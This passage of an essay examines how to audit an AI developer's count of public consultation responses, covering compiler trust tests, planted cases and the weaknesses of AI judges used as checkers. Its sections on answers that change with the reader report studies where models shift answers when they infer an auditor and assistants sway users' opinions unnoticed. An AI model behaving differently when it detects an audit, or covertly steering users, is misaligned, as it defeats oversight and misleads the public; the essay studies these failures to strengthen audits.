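1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The new compiler should do what the source code specifies, although its executable code will probably look different from the suspect's.
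2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare this second result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The two should be identical if the suspect is honest, because both came from compilers that follow the same source code. A hidden fault in the suspect would show up as a difference. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on several compilers. It exposed a Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted on purpose, and showed that a version of GCC, a widely used compiler, matched its source code exactly.

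The main assumption is that the second compiler has no hidden fault that would affect the test, though it can be slow or even malicious in other ways. Both compilers must also interpret the source code the same way, and the suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input. A successful test shows only that the suspect compiler matches its source code, which may itself contain something harmful. People still have to read the source code, but that is much easier than reading executable code.

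Anyone who thinks the second compiler also needs checking can choose another one, or write one in secret, and run the test again. An attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that a sceptic might use. In a discussion of Wheeler's work on the Secure Coding mailing list, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people accept something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that the test can treat other components as part of the compiler. Sceptics would still have to trust something, but they could choose it themselves instead of accepting the developer's choice.

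### Whether the regress is only a matter of cost

A more practical reply is that a chain of checks can work without being perfect, as long as each layer takes less effort to check than the one below it, until almost anyone can do the last check. The invented consultation fits this description quite well, assuming each response takes two minutes to read.

| Reader | Responses | Time |
|---|---|---|
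| Auditor | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| Inspector | 200 of the auditor's 1,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Second inspector | 40 of the inspector's 200 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Member of the public | 8 of the second inspector's 40 | 16 minutes |

If each layer does a fifth of the work of the one below, even an endless chain of auditors would take only 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as long as the first auditor's reading, or about 42 hours.

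Small checks also catch fewer mistakes. The developer's tool wrongly counted 6.5% of the responses as support. If the auditor and inspector had both copied its answers, a sample of 40 would have a 93% chance of containing at least one of these mistakes. A sample of eight would have only a 42% chance, and a single mistake could be an honest slip. But if 20 members of the public each read a different eight of the auditor's full 1,000 responses, together they would find about ten mistakes on average.

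The reply is right about the cost of labour, but it overlooks bribery. Bribing the second inspector could protect the full $1 million, even though that inspection takes little more than an hour. The last check should therefore be one that many strangers can do. An auditor might bribe one inspector, but would struggle to find and bribe everyone who might download the responses.

### Planting cases in the invented consultation

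The body that appoints the auditor could test the auditor by writing 40 fake responses and adding them to the random sample of 1,000. Each would clearly oppose the new rule, but in a way the developer's tool tends to count as support, such as praising ethics for three paragraphs and then rejecting the rule in one sentence. The body should add them after the developer has finished its count, so that they can't affect the consultation, and remove them before anyone calculates the audit's result.

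A careful reader might classify 36 of the 40 correctly. An auditor who read a fifth of the sample and copied the tool's answers for the rest would get about seven right, and one who copied everything would get none. The score should also cover ordinary responses whose meaning is obvious. Otherwise an auditor could score well by marking everything as opposition, just as Bob could report a mismatch every night.

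Rahman's conditions apply here too. The developer can't run the test, because it might give the auditor the answers. The appointing body must be able to prove that it didn't change the answers afterwards. It could do this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the answers before the audit starts. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the answers, and changing even one answer would produce a different code. With a suitable method, nobody can work out the answers from the code.

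Hurwicz observed that some rules need no human guards, and gave the example of spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. A fingerprint similarly enforces one narrow rule. But it can't stop an employee from selling the list, and the KPMG leak shows that such lists attract buyers. The body could write several hundred cases and let a computer choose 40 at the last moment, so that no employee knew which ones the auditor would see.

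The body could test the inspector by secretly asking an auditor to misclassify a few responses, as Rahman's owner asks Friday to shirk. But auditors and inspectors may know each other well enough to share the secret. The body could reduce this risk by using two auditors and instructing only one, without telling the inspector which. It would have to correct the deliberate mistakes before publishing the audit.

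Repeatable checks can catch some faults that planted cases would miss. The developer could publish its counting rules and the responses of people who consent, with private details removed. Anyone could then recount those responses with their own readers or software. The result might differ a little from the full count, because people who consent to publication may not be typical. The auditor would have to check the unpublished responses.

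The developer could also give every respondent a receipt with a fingerprint of their response, and publish the fingerprints of all the responses it counted. Suppose it had dropped 500 of the 20,000, or 2.5%. If 100 randomly chosen people looked for their own fingerprint, the chance that at least one would find it missing is

1 − 0.975^100 = 92%

This wouldn't depend on any single inspector being honest. But it wouldn't expose responses the developer invented, because there would be nobody to complain about them. To catch those, the auditor would have to contact a sample of the supposed respondents.

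### Questions with no right answer to plant

A planted case needs a known answer, and many judgments about values don't have one. Suppose someone writes that the assistant should speak up if they are about to hurt somebody, but they don't want lectures. One careful reader might count this as support for the rule, another as opposition, and a third as neither. If the appointing body planted such a response, it would have to decide the right answer itself. An auditor paid for accuracy would then learn to match the body's opinions, and the body could influence the count through its answer key.

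Respondents could supply part of the key. The auditor could contact 100 people whose responses were unclear and ask how they would like the developer to count those responses. Their answers would give a fair standard for unclear wording. This wouldn't help with people who are undecided, and some people may have changed their minds since they wrote, perhaps after another conversation with the assistant.

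Other parts of the audit have no answer key. Nobody can plant a test case in which the assistant changed a respondent's view, because nobody knows what a real respondent would have written without the assistant. There is also no correct answer to whether staff should adopt a rule that 55.5% of people support if many of the others object strongly.

Repeating the work doesn't settle these questions either. Suppose careful readers agree on only 75% of the unclear responses. A backcheck of 40 such responses would find about ten differences even if the auditor had read every one carefully. Penalizing the auditor for those differences would punish honest work and encourage the auditor to guess what the inspector would say. The auditor should instead publish how often the readers disagreed and why, so that people who reject the auditor's interpretation can argue for a different one.

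## How AI tools can bring the influence back into an audit

Planted cases, backchecks and recounts involve a lot of reading, so auditors and inspectors will probably want AI tools to help. But an auditor's tool may misread the same responses as the developer's tool did, or favour responses that an AI helped to write. The influence the auditor was looking for would then affect the audit too.

### The case for using AI tools

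A tool can read every record, whereas a person usually has time only for a sample. In the invented case, a random sample of 1,000 responses is enough to estimate support for the new rule, but it could easily miss a rare problem. If 40 of the 20,000 respondents mentioned that the assistant had talked them into their answer, the sample would include two on average. A tool could search all the responses and pass the likely cases to a person. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that some auditors already use AI agents to test whole sets of records.

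People also make mistakes, and they disagree about what a response means. Some of the best evidence comes from Consult, a tool the UK government built to help with its roughly 600 public consultations a year. Consult suggests themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model matches every response to the themes. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, describes a test on a consultation about disability benefits. Two people reviewing the same responses settled on identical themes for 65% of them, while one person reviewing Consult's choices left 73% unchanged.

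This comparison favours the tool, because every reviewer saw Consult's themes before choosing. Two people who edit the same draft tend to end up further from each other than from the draft. If each reviewer had changed 27% of the choices at random, they would have agreed on about 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% of responses, and Consult would have looked more consistent than the reviewers however good or bad it was. Still, the reviewers could have changed anything they disagreed with, so Consult probably handled most of the responses reasonably well.

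The Consult test used a real consultation, and one study of how models adapt to the person asking used real audit questionnaires. Most other evidence on the weaknesses of these tools comes from different tasks, such as exam questions and medical advice. No experiment seems to have tested AI tools in an audit of how a developer set its AI's values.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An auditor might check the developer's tool with a model from another company. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and often they don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes,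 but the most accurate models also shared many, even when different companies had built them.

When one model marks another's work in an audit, shared mistakes distort the result because the judge accepts false answers that match its own errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much more often two models' answers agreed than their accuracy alone would explain. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

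Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and smaller, openly available ones, though the smaller ones made far more mistakes.

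Adding judges may achieve less than an auditor expects. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families supplied about as much information as two independent ones. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models shared many errors with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge.

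Some of these shared errors may be correct answers. Researchers compare models with a reference answer, and if that answer is wrong, every model that gets the question right appears to share a mistake. This is a particular concern where the reference is a matter of judgment. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models tended to differ from human raters in the same direction, but the human raters may have been the unusual ones. Still, the results for questions with clear answers are enough to show that a tool from another company isn't automatically an independent check.

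In the invented case, suppose the auditor's tool also wrongly counts 1,300 of the 4,000 unclear responses as support. To save time, the auditor has people read only the responses that the two tools classify differently.

| How far the two tools' mistakes overlap | Developer's mistakes that readers find | Support according to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| By chance only (about 420 responses) | 880 | 57.6% |
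| 70% (910 responses) | 390 | 60% |
| Completely (1,300 responses) | 0 | 62% |

Even if the two tools' mistakes were unrelated, the auditor would overstate the correct figure of 55.5% by about two percentage points, because both tools would misjudge some of the same responses by chance.

### Judges that favour familiar writing

Models that judge writing may also favour text they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024), an early study, had models compare summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries preferred them more strongly. But a model may prefer its own work because that work is better, so later researchers looked for ways to separate bias from quality.

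One way to check whether an AI judge favors its own writing is to compare its rankings with other judges' rankings of the same text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven ranked it, and all eight models showed this tendency. In simulated conversations with patients, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

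The preference extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older models, with no model judging its own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. This difference remained after controlling for which answers human readers preferred. Much of it seems to come from familiarity, because each word or word fragment in an answer was about twice as predictable to a judge from the same family, and controlling for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%.

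A model can also pick up another company's style from its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used those three as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the small models trained on their own answers, with win rates about a quarter above the average of the two judges' figures. There was almost no such effect between GPT-4o and Llama. But an auditor who buys a tool from a different company would also need to ask whose text it was trained on.

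Two studies suggest that researchers have exaggerated the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge is most likely to choose its own wrong answer on questions it finds hard, where it may be close to guessing. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. On average, this rate accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and for a few models it was large.

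Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The same models then scored the selections. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and for differences between judges. But models scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another language model's, even if the label was false.

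The studies suggest that judges respond mainly to familiar writing and to information about authorship. Removing style eliminated the blind preference, and controlling for predictability reduced it. Roytburg and colleagues' correction is a good reason to distrust the largest early estimates. It applies less directly to Ansari and colleagues, who compared judges on the same answers, although they didn't use the same control.

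In the invented case, an auditor's tool from the developer's model family could rate the assisted half of the responses as clearer or more persuasive than equally good ones that people wrote alone. This should matter little if the tool only counts people for and against the rule, but it would matter more if the tool picks out quotations, grades arguments or selects responses for closer review.

Suppose the assisted and unassisted groups held the same views before the assistant moved 1,200 people. Support would then be 61.5% among assisted respondents and 49.5% among the rest. If the auditor's tool selected 100 responses as representative and took 60 of them from the assisted group instead of 50, support in the selection would be

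0.6 × 61.5% + 0.4 × 49.5% = 56.7%

which is only 1.2 points above the correct count. The worse effect would be on the quality of the arguments that readers see. The selected supporters would have more polished prose, and the case for the rule might look stronger than it did in the full set of responses. The bias could also run the other way, because a tool that removes near-duplicates might discard many assisted responses for sounding alike.

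### What drops out of a summary

A summary has to leave things out, and the views of small groups are the easiest to lose. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising public opinion. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. The models summarised the opinions, and a separate model estimated how well each summary represented each person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries scored lower for people who thought their views were unusual, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

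The researchers then used software to find opinions that differed in content from the rest. These opinions also received lower scores, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the gap. The two methods identified largely different people. Many people who felt they were in a minority had expressed fairly common views but sounded unsure of them, and people with unusual arguments often didn't know their arguments were unusual.

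These gaps are modest, and they depend on a scoring model whose scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). The study shows that AI summaries have this weakness, but it compared AI models only with each other, so it does not show that human summaries would be fairer. A tired official summarising 1,000 opinions might lose even more of the unusual ones.

The test of Consult doesn't establish whether it preserves rare views. Reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by only half a place in the rankings, but this comparison left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. The evaluators had a sensible reason to exclude these themes, since a few corrections can move a rare theme many places. They also found that Consult did equally well for people with and without a disability. But reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they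 removed, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. In 4.5% of responses, reviewers found a point that wasn't on the list of themes.

Officials can open the original responses in Consult. DSIT's *Consult*, the UK technology department's record of the tool, describes the tool's charts as an initial indication of the themes. Rare views are safe only if somebody also reads the original responses.

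Suppose that 900 respondents to the invented consultation, or 4.5%, warn that unrequested ethical remarks would drive away people who come to the assistant in distress. The developer's tool could correctly count all 900 as opponents but leave their reason out of its summary. The staff would then adopt the rule without considering the warning. An auditor who recounted the votes would find these 900 counted correctly. If the auditor also used an AI summary to decide which issues to examine, that summary could omit the warning too.

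### Answers that change with the reader

A model's answer can depend on who seems to be asking. In a study that the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and the rest were celebrities, ordinary Americans and invented employees of the AI figures' organisations. The researchers supplied names and email addresses through Claude Code, a programming tool that already includes the user's email address in the text the model reads.

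The average differences were small. Compared with ordinary users, when the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effect was larger for some individuals, with confidence falling by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. The researchers also tried her identity on 24 models from six families, and confidence fell in 22. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials, so an auditor reading it would rarely notice the influence.

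Political questions can produce much larger differences. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) repeated three tests that researchers use to audit models for political bias. They collected 30,990 answers from six models and varied only how the person asking introduced themselves. Without an introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 divisive survey questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

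The models also seemed to recognise an audit. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe who was asking a question that had no introduction, 94% of the answers described a researcher, pollster or academic. The models predicted 75% of the time that this person would want the Democratic answer. These descriptions may not reflect how a model produces its answers, but the evidence that the answers changed doesn't depend on them.

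Both studies apply when an auditor tests the assistant in the invented case. To find out whether it pushed people towards the new rule, the auditor might ask it about the rule and read the replies. If the questions sound like an audit, the assistant may answer differently than it did when people were writing their responses. Records of those people's conversations with it would be better evidence.

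The assistant may also have served some respondents worse than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested how the accuracy of three models varied with a user's English proficiency, education and country of origin, and found that vulnerable users were more likely to get poor answers. Someone with weak English might have received a less accurate explanation of the proposed rule, and an auditor who tested the assistant only in fluent English would miss this.

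It's less clear how much the reader's identity affects sorting. If it changed the classification of 1.5% of the 4,000 unclear responses, an effect about as small as Transluce's averages, 60 responses would be reclassified and the total would change by 0.3 percentage points. If it changed 28%, the smallest shift Törnberg and Schimmel found with a conservative questioner, 1,120 responses would be reclassified and the total could change by 5.6 points. The lower figure is more plausible because sorting involves classifying what somebody else wrote, not answering a question about one's own views. But neither study tested sorting, so an auditor who reruns the developer's tool should check whether the result depends on whose account runs it.

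### Reviewers who already rely on AI

People can check a tool's work, but they tend to accept its suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct, but for only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

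Reviewers of Consult's work faced a similar temptation. They took a median of 19 seconds per response, and Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median of 23 seconds for an earlier test on a Scottish consultation. Many responses were short and reviewers spent longer on the long ones, so these times don't prove carelessness. But nobody can tell how many of the unchanged themes reviewers would have chosen without Consult's suggestions.

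Suppose the auditor of the invented consultation shows human readers the developer's classifications for a sample of 1,000 responses. About 65 of the classifications would be wrong. If the readers corrected only half of these errors, the auditor would estimate support at about 58.8% instead of 55.5%, and could still truthfully report that a person had checked every response in the sample.

Hiding the classifications would prevent this, but the readers' earlier use of AI may still influence them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their own opinions in a later survey moved towards it.

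Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people writing about several social issues. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias didn't protect them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had people talk with a politically slanted model before giving opinions and dividing up a budget. Participants moved towards the model's position even when it went against their own party. Those who knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

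In all three studies, the researchers made the assistants biased on purpose and measured opinions soon afterwards, so the results don't show whether ordinary assistants change people's minds this much, or how long the changes last. But they show that the 1,200 changed opinions in the invented case are possible, and that the people concerned might sincerely deny any influence. An auditor who only asked them whether the assistant had changed their minds would probably count too few.

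Regularly using AI may also affect how people work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% before it was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

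There seems to be no comparable study of people who read consultation responses. But someone who has used the developer's assistant every day for two years may have picked up some of its habits. If the assistant usually interprets praise for ethics as agreement with ethical rules, that interpretation may come to seem natural to them. The auditor would then be comparing the tool with a human standard that the tool had helped to form.

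### Buying the tool from the developer

The auditor may also be a customer of the developer it audits. The developer's models may be the best available, and the auditor's staff may already know how to use them. METR used Anthropic's models in its November assessment of the company. Large accounting firms are customers of AI developers too. In October 2025, Deloitte announced that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

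Accountants' independence rules don't fit well when an auditor uses AI tools from the developer being audited. In the United States, an auditor may generally buy a client's products as an ordinary customer. This makes sense for electricity or phone service, which doesn't help the auditor decide whether the client's accounts are right. But an AI tool from the developer would help the auditor judge the developer.

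Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that an AI agent working for an independent auditor may still run on the audited company's systems or hold the company's login details. They propose grading an audit separately on who controls the auditor, which technical components the two sides share, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence, then giving the whole audit the lowest of the three grades. Under this scheme, an auditor appointed and paid by a regulator would still receive a low grade if it relied on the developer's model.

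To illustrate the danger, they calculate how well a company's own audit team would do if it used a second AI agent from the same model family and relied on the provider's logs. With their assumed figures, the audit would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. That result depends heavily on the assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's and that the internal team reports only 60% of what it finds. The result is calculated, not measured, and there seems to be no experiment on auditors who buy their tools from the company they audit.

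If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the auditor's questions unless the contract and the technical arrangements prevent it. In the invented case, the developer's staff could learn that the auditor had started looking into the 4,000 unclear responses and prepare an explanation before the auditor asked for one. The developer could also update or retire the model, so an inspector trying to repeat the auditor's work two years later might get different answers or none at all.

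An auditor could avoid these two risks by running a copy of the model on its own computers, if the developer agreed to provide one. The copy would keep working after the developer retired the original, and the developer couldn't watch the auditor use it. But the copy would still misread the same 1,300 responses.

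## Testing and limiting the AI tools an auditor uses

A second AI tool adds less the more often it makes mistakes on the same responses as the first. An auditor can therefore look for a tool that makes mistakes on different responses than the developer's tool does, and can have people read a sample of responses to measure the mistakes that remain.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose one reviewer misses a fault with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is p₁ × p₂. If their misses tend to coincide, the chance is higher:

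P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. When each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09, so the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
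|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column matters most to an auditor, who wants to find faults the developer's tool missed. A tool that catches 90% of all faults may catch only 40% of the missed ones. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.56 among three leading models.

An auditor may therefore catch more of the faults that the developer's tool misses by using a weaker tool that tends to miss different ones. Suppose a small open model misses 25% of faults, but the correlation between its misses and those of the developer's tool is only 0.07, as it was between the leading and smaller models in the same study. Then 3.4% of faults would get past both tools, compared with 6% for two leading models. The small model would probably also raise more false alarms, which people would have to sort through.

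For a larger panel, statisticians use a formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys. If n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgment is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Three leading models with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3 / 2.12 = 1.4. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.44 no number of extra reviewers would be worth more than about 2.3 independent ones.

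### Nine judges with two votes

This formula produced the estimate that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple gave the nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.18 effective votes.

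The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that a panel of equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent judges, the figure would have been around 0.02%. An auditor who reads only the responses on which AI tools disagree would miss these shared errors.

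Using models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was only 0.05 higher between models from the same company, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

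Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli counted the most popular answer as correct. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, though, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task. This comparison somewhat favors people, because those being scored came from the group that had set the correct answers.

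The number of independent judges that a group of models is equivalent to varies with the models and the task. Hossain and colleagues found that ten openly available models were together equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, the instructions or the random start of training did not remove the shared errors.

The formula also doesn't give the share of faults that an entire panel will miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two imaginary groups in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is about 0.44. In one group, some faults fool every reviewer, and 4.6% of faults get past all nine reviewers. In the other, faults only vary in difficulty, and 0.9% get past all nine. Results from any two reviewers would look the same in both groups, so an auditor would have to test at least three tools on known faults to tell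 which group the tools resemble.

### Grading three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander base the grades in their September 2026 audit protocol on the same two formulas. Each audit receives three grades from 0 to 3, and the lowest is its overall grade.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two sides share | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
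| 0 | The audited side reviews itself | The same model version and tools | The AI system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some tools or hosting, but a different model version | Whoever runs the system or keeps its logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Only someone who falsified a record before its signing |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI components, for the checks that matter | Only someone who broke the secure hardware behind the records |

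If either side won't disclose what its tools run on, the technology grade can't be higher than 1. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the opinion. Each important record must also include a statement of what it covers, because a genuine and unaltered file can still be incomplete. In the invented case, the developer would have to say whether its file held all 20,000 responses.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how many faults each kind of audit would find and report among those the audited system missed. Their model multiplies the chance that an auditor reports a fault (60%, 90% or 100% for control grades 1 to 3) by the chance that the auditor's tool catches it (10%, 29%, 51% or 86% for technology grades 0 to 3). The result is zero if the fault would leave no trace in the available records. The table shows each kind of audit's lowest detection rate across four types of fault.

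| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Overall grade | Modelled detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 9% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Company's own team, unrelated technology, best records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 52% |
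| Outside firm, different supplier, tamper-evident records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 46% |
| Outside firm, unrelated technology, best records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated technology, best records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 86% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from numbers they chose, and nobody has measured them in real audits. One input comes from Kohli's panel, which judged sentences, not audit evidence. Under a less generous assumption about unrelated technology, the 77% falls to 46%. Their 5.9% for a company's own team, on faults that ordinary logs do show, could be from 2% to 16% under other plausible assumptions.

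The argument for counting only the lowest grade is that a dishonest party will attack an audit at its weakest point, so excellent records don't help if the auditor is willing to sign anything. When Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades, it overstated the modelled detection rate for the worst type of fault in 27% of them, while averaging the three grades overstated it in 92%.

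But the rule ranks some audits wrongly. In the table, a company's own team with unrelated technology gets a lower grade than an outside firm that detects less, and one audit with a grade of 1 detects 0% while another detects 52%. Multiplying the three grades predicted detection slightly better than taking the lowest. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the lowest as a summary. Their test compares the rule only with their own model, so it can't show whether either matches reality.

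The rule makes most sense where someone is trying to deceive the auditor. In the invented case, the tool's 1,300 mistakes are accidental and nobody exploited the audit's weakest point to hide them, so a strong grade for technology could partly make up for a weaker one for control. The model also leaves out faults that human auditors find themselves, which in this audit would probably be most of them. A grade of 0 is a good reason to distrust an audit, but comparing auditors by their lowest grades is a poor way to choose between them.

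### What accounting regulators ask for

Accounting regulators have so far asked for much less. On March 30, 2026, the FRC published guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, which can carry out several steps towards a goal on its own. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three categories. A tool's output may be wrong, people may misuse a correct output, or a firm's methods may fall short of auditing standards even if the tool works and people use it as intended. The guidance also warns that a small error in one component can grow as other components process it. In the invented case, the staff read a summary built on the tool's classifications, so a misclassification could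 become an unqualified claim about what the public wants.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four ways to reduce the risks: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms use professional judgment to decide how much of each to do. None of the three risk categories specifically covers auditors who use a tool that comes from the company they are auditing. Firms may also know little about how well their tools work. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, an earlier FRC review found that none of the six largest UK firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

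In the United States, older standards still govern most uses of AI in audits, as the accountants' society CalCPA explains. One of them, a PCAOB rule on audit evidence, covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed on to its auditors. The auditors must evaluate this information by learning where it came from and how the company handled it, and by testing either the information or the company's controls over it. The rule fits the invented case well, because members of the public wrote the 20,000 responses and the developer received, stored and supplied them. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough, though the PCAOB (2025) has published examples.

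QC 1000, a new PCAOB standard on audit firms' quality control, takes effect on December 15, 2026, according to Hagy (2026), *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*. It covers a firm's whole system of quality control, not AI in particular. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), PCAOB board member Christina Ho said that auditors needed clear principles for validating AI models, documenting their use and controlling quality.

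In October 2026, the AICPA advised auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). An auditor who did the same for the consultation would ask which tools produced the 62% figure before accepting it as a starting point.

All of this applies to audits of company accounts. It doesn't bind an auditor of AI values, but whoever appoints one could write stricter and more specific rules into the contract.

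### A procedure for the auditor's tools

For the invented consultation, the contract could require these steps.

1. The auditor declares the supplier, model and version behind every AI tool it uses, and the developer does the same for its summary tool. If nobody can establish what a tool runs on, the auditor assumes that it is related to the developer's.
2. The auditor uses a tool from a different model family. Since a different supplier is weak evidence of different mistakes, the auditor first tries several tools on a few hundred responses that people have already classified. It then chooses the one that catches the most of the developer's mistakes at an acceptable rate of false alarms.
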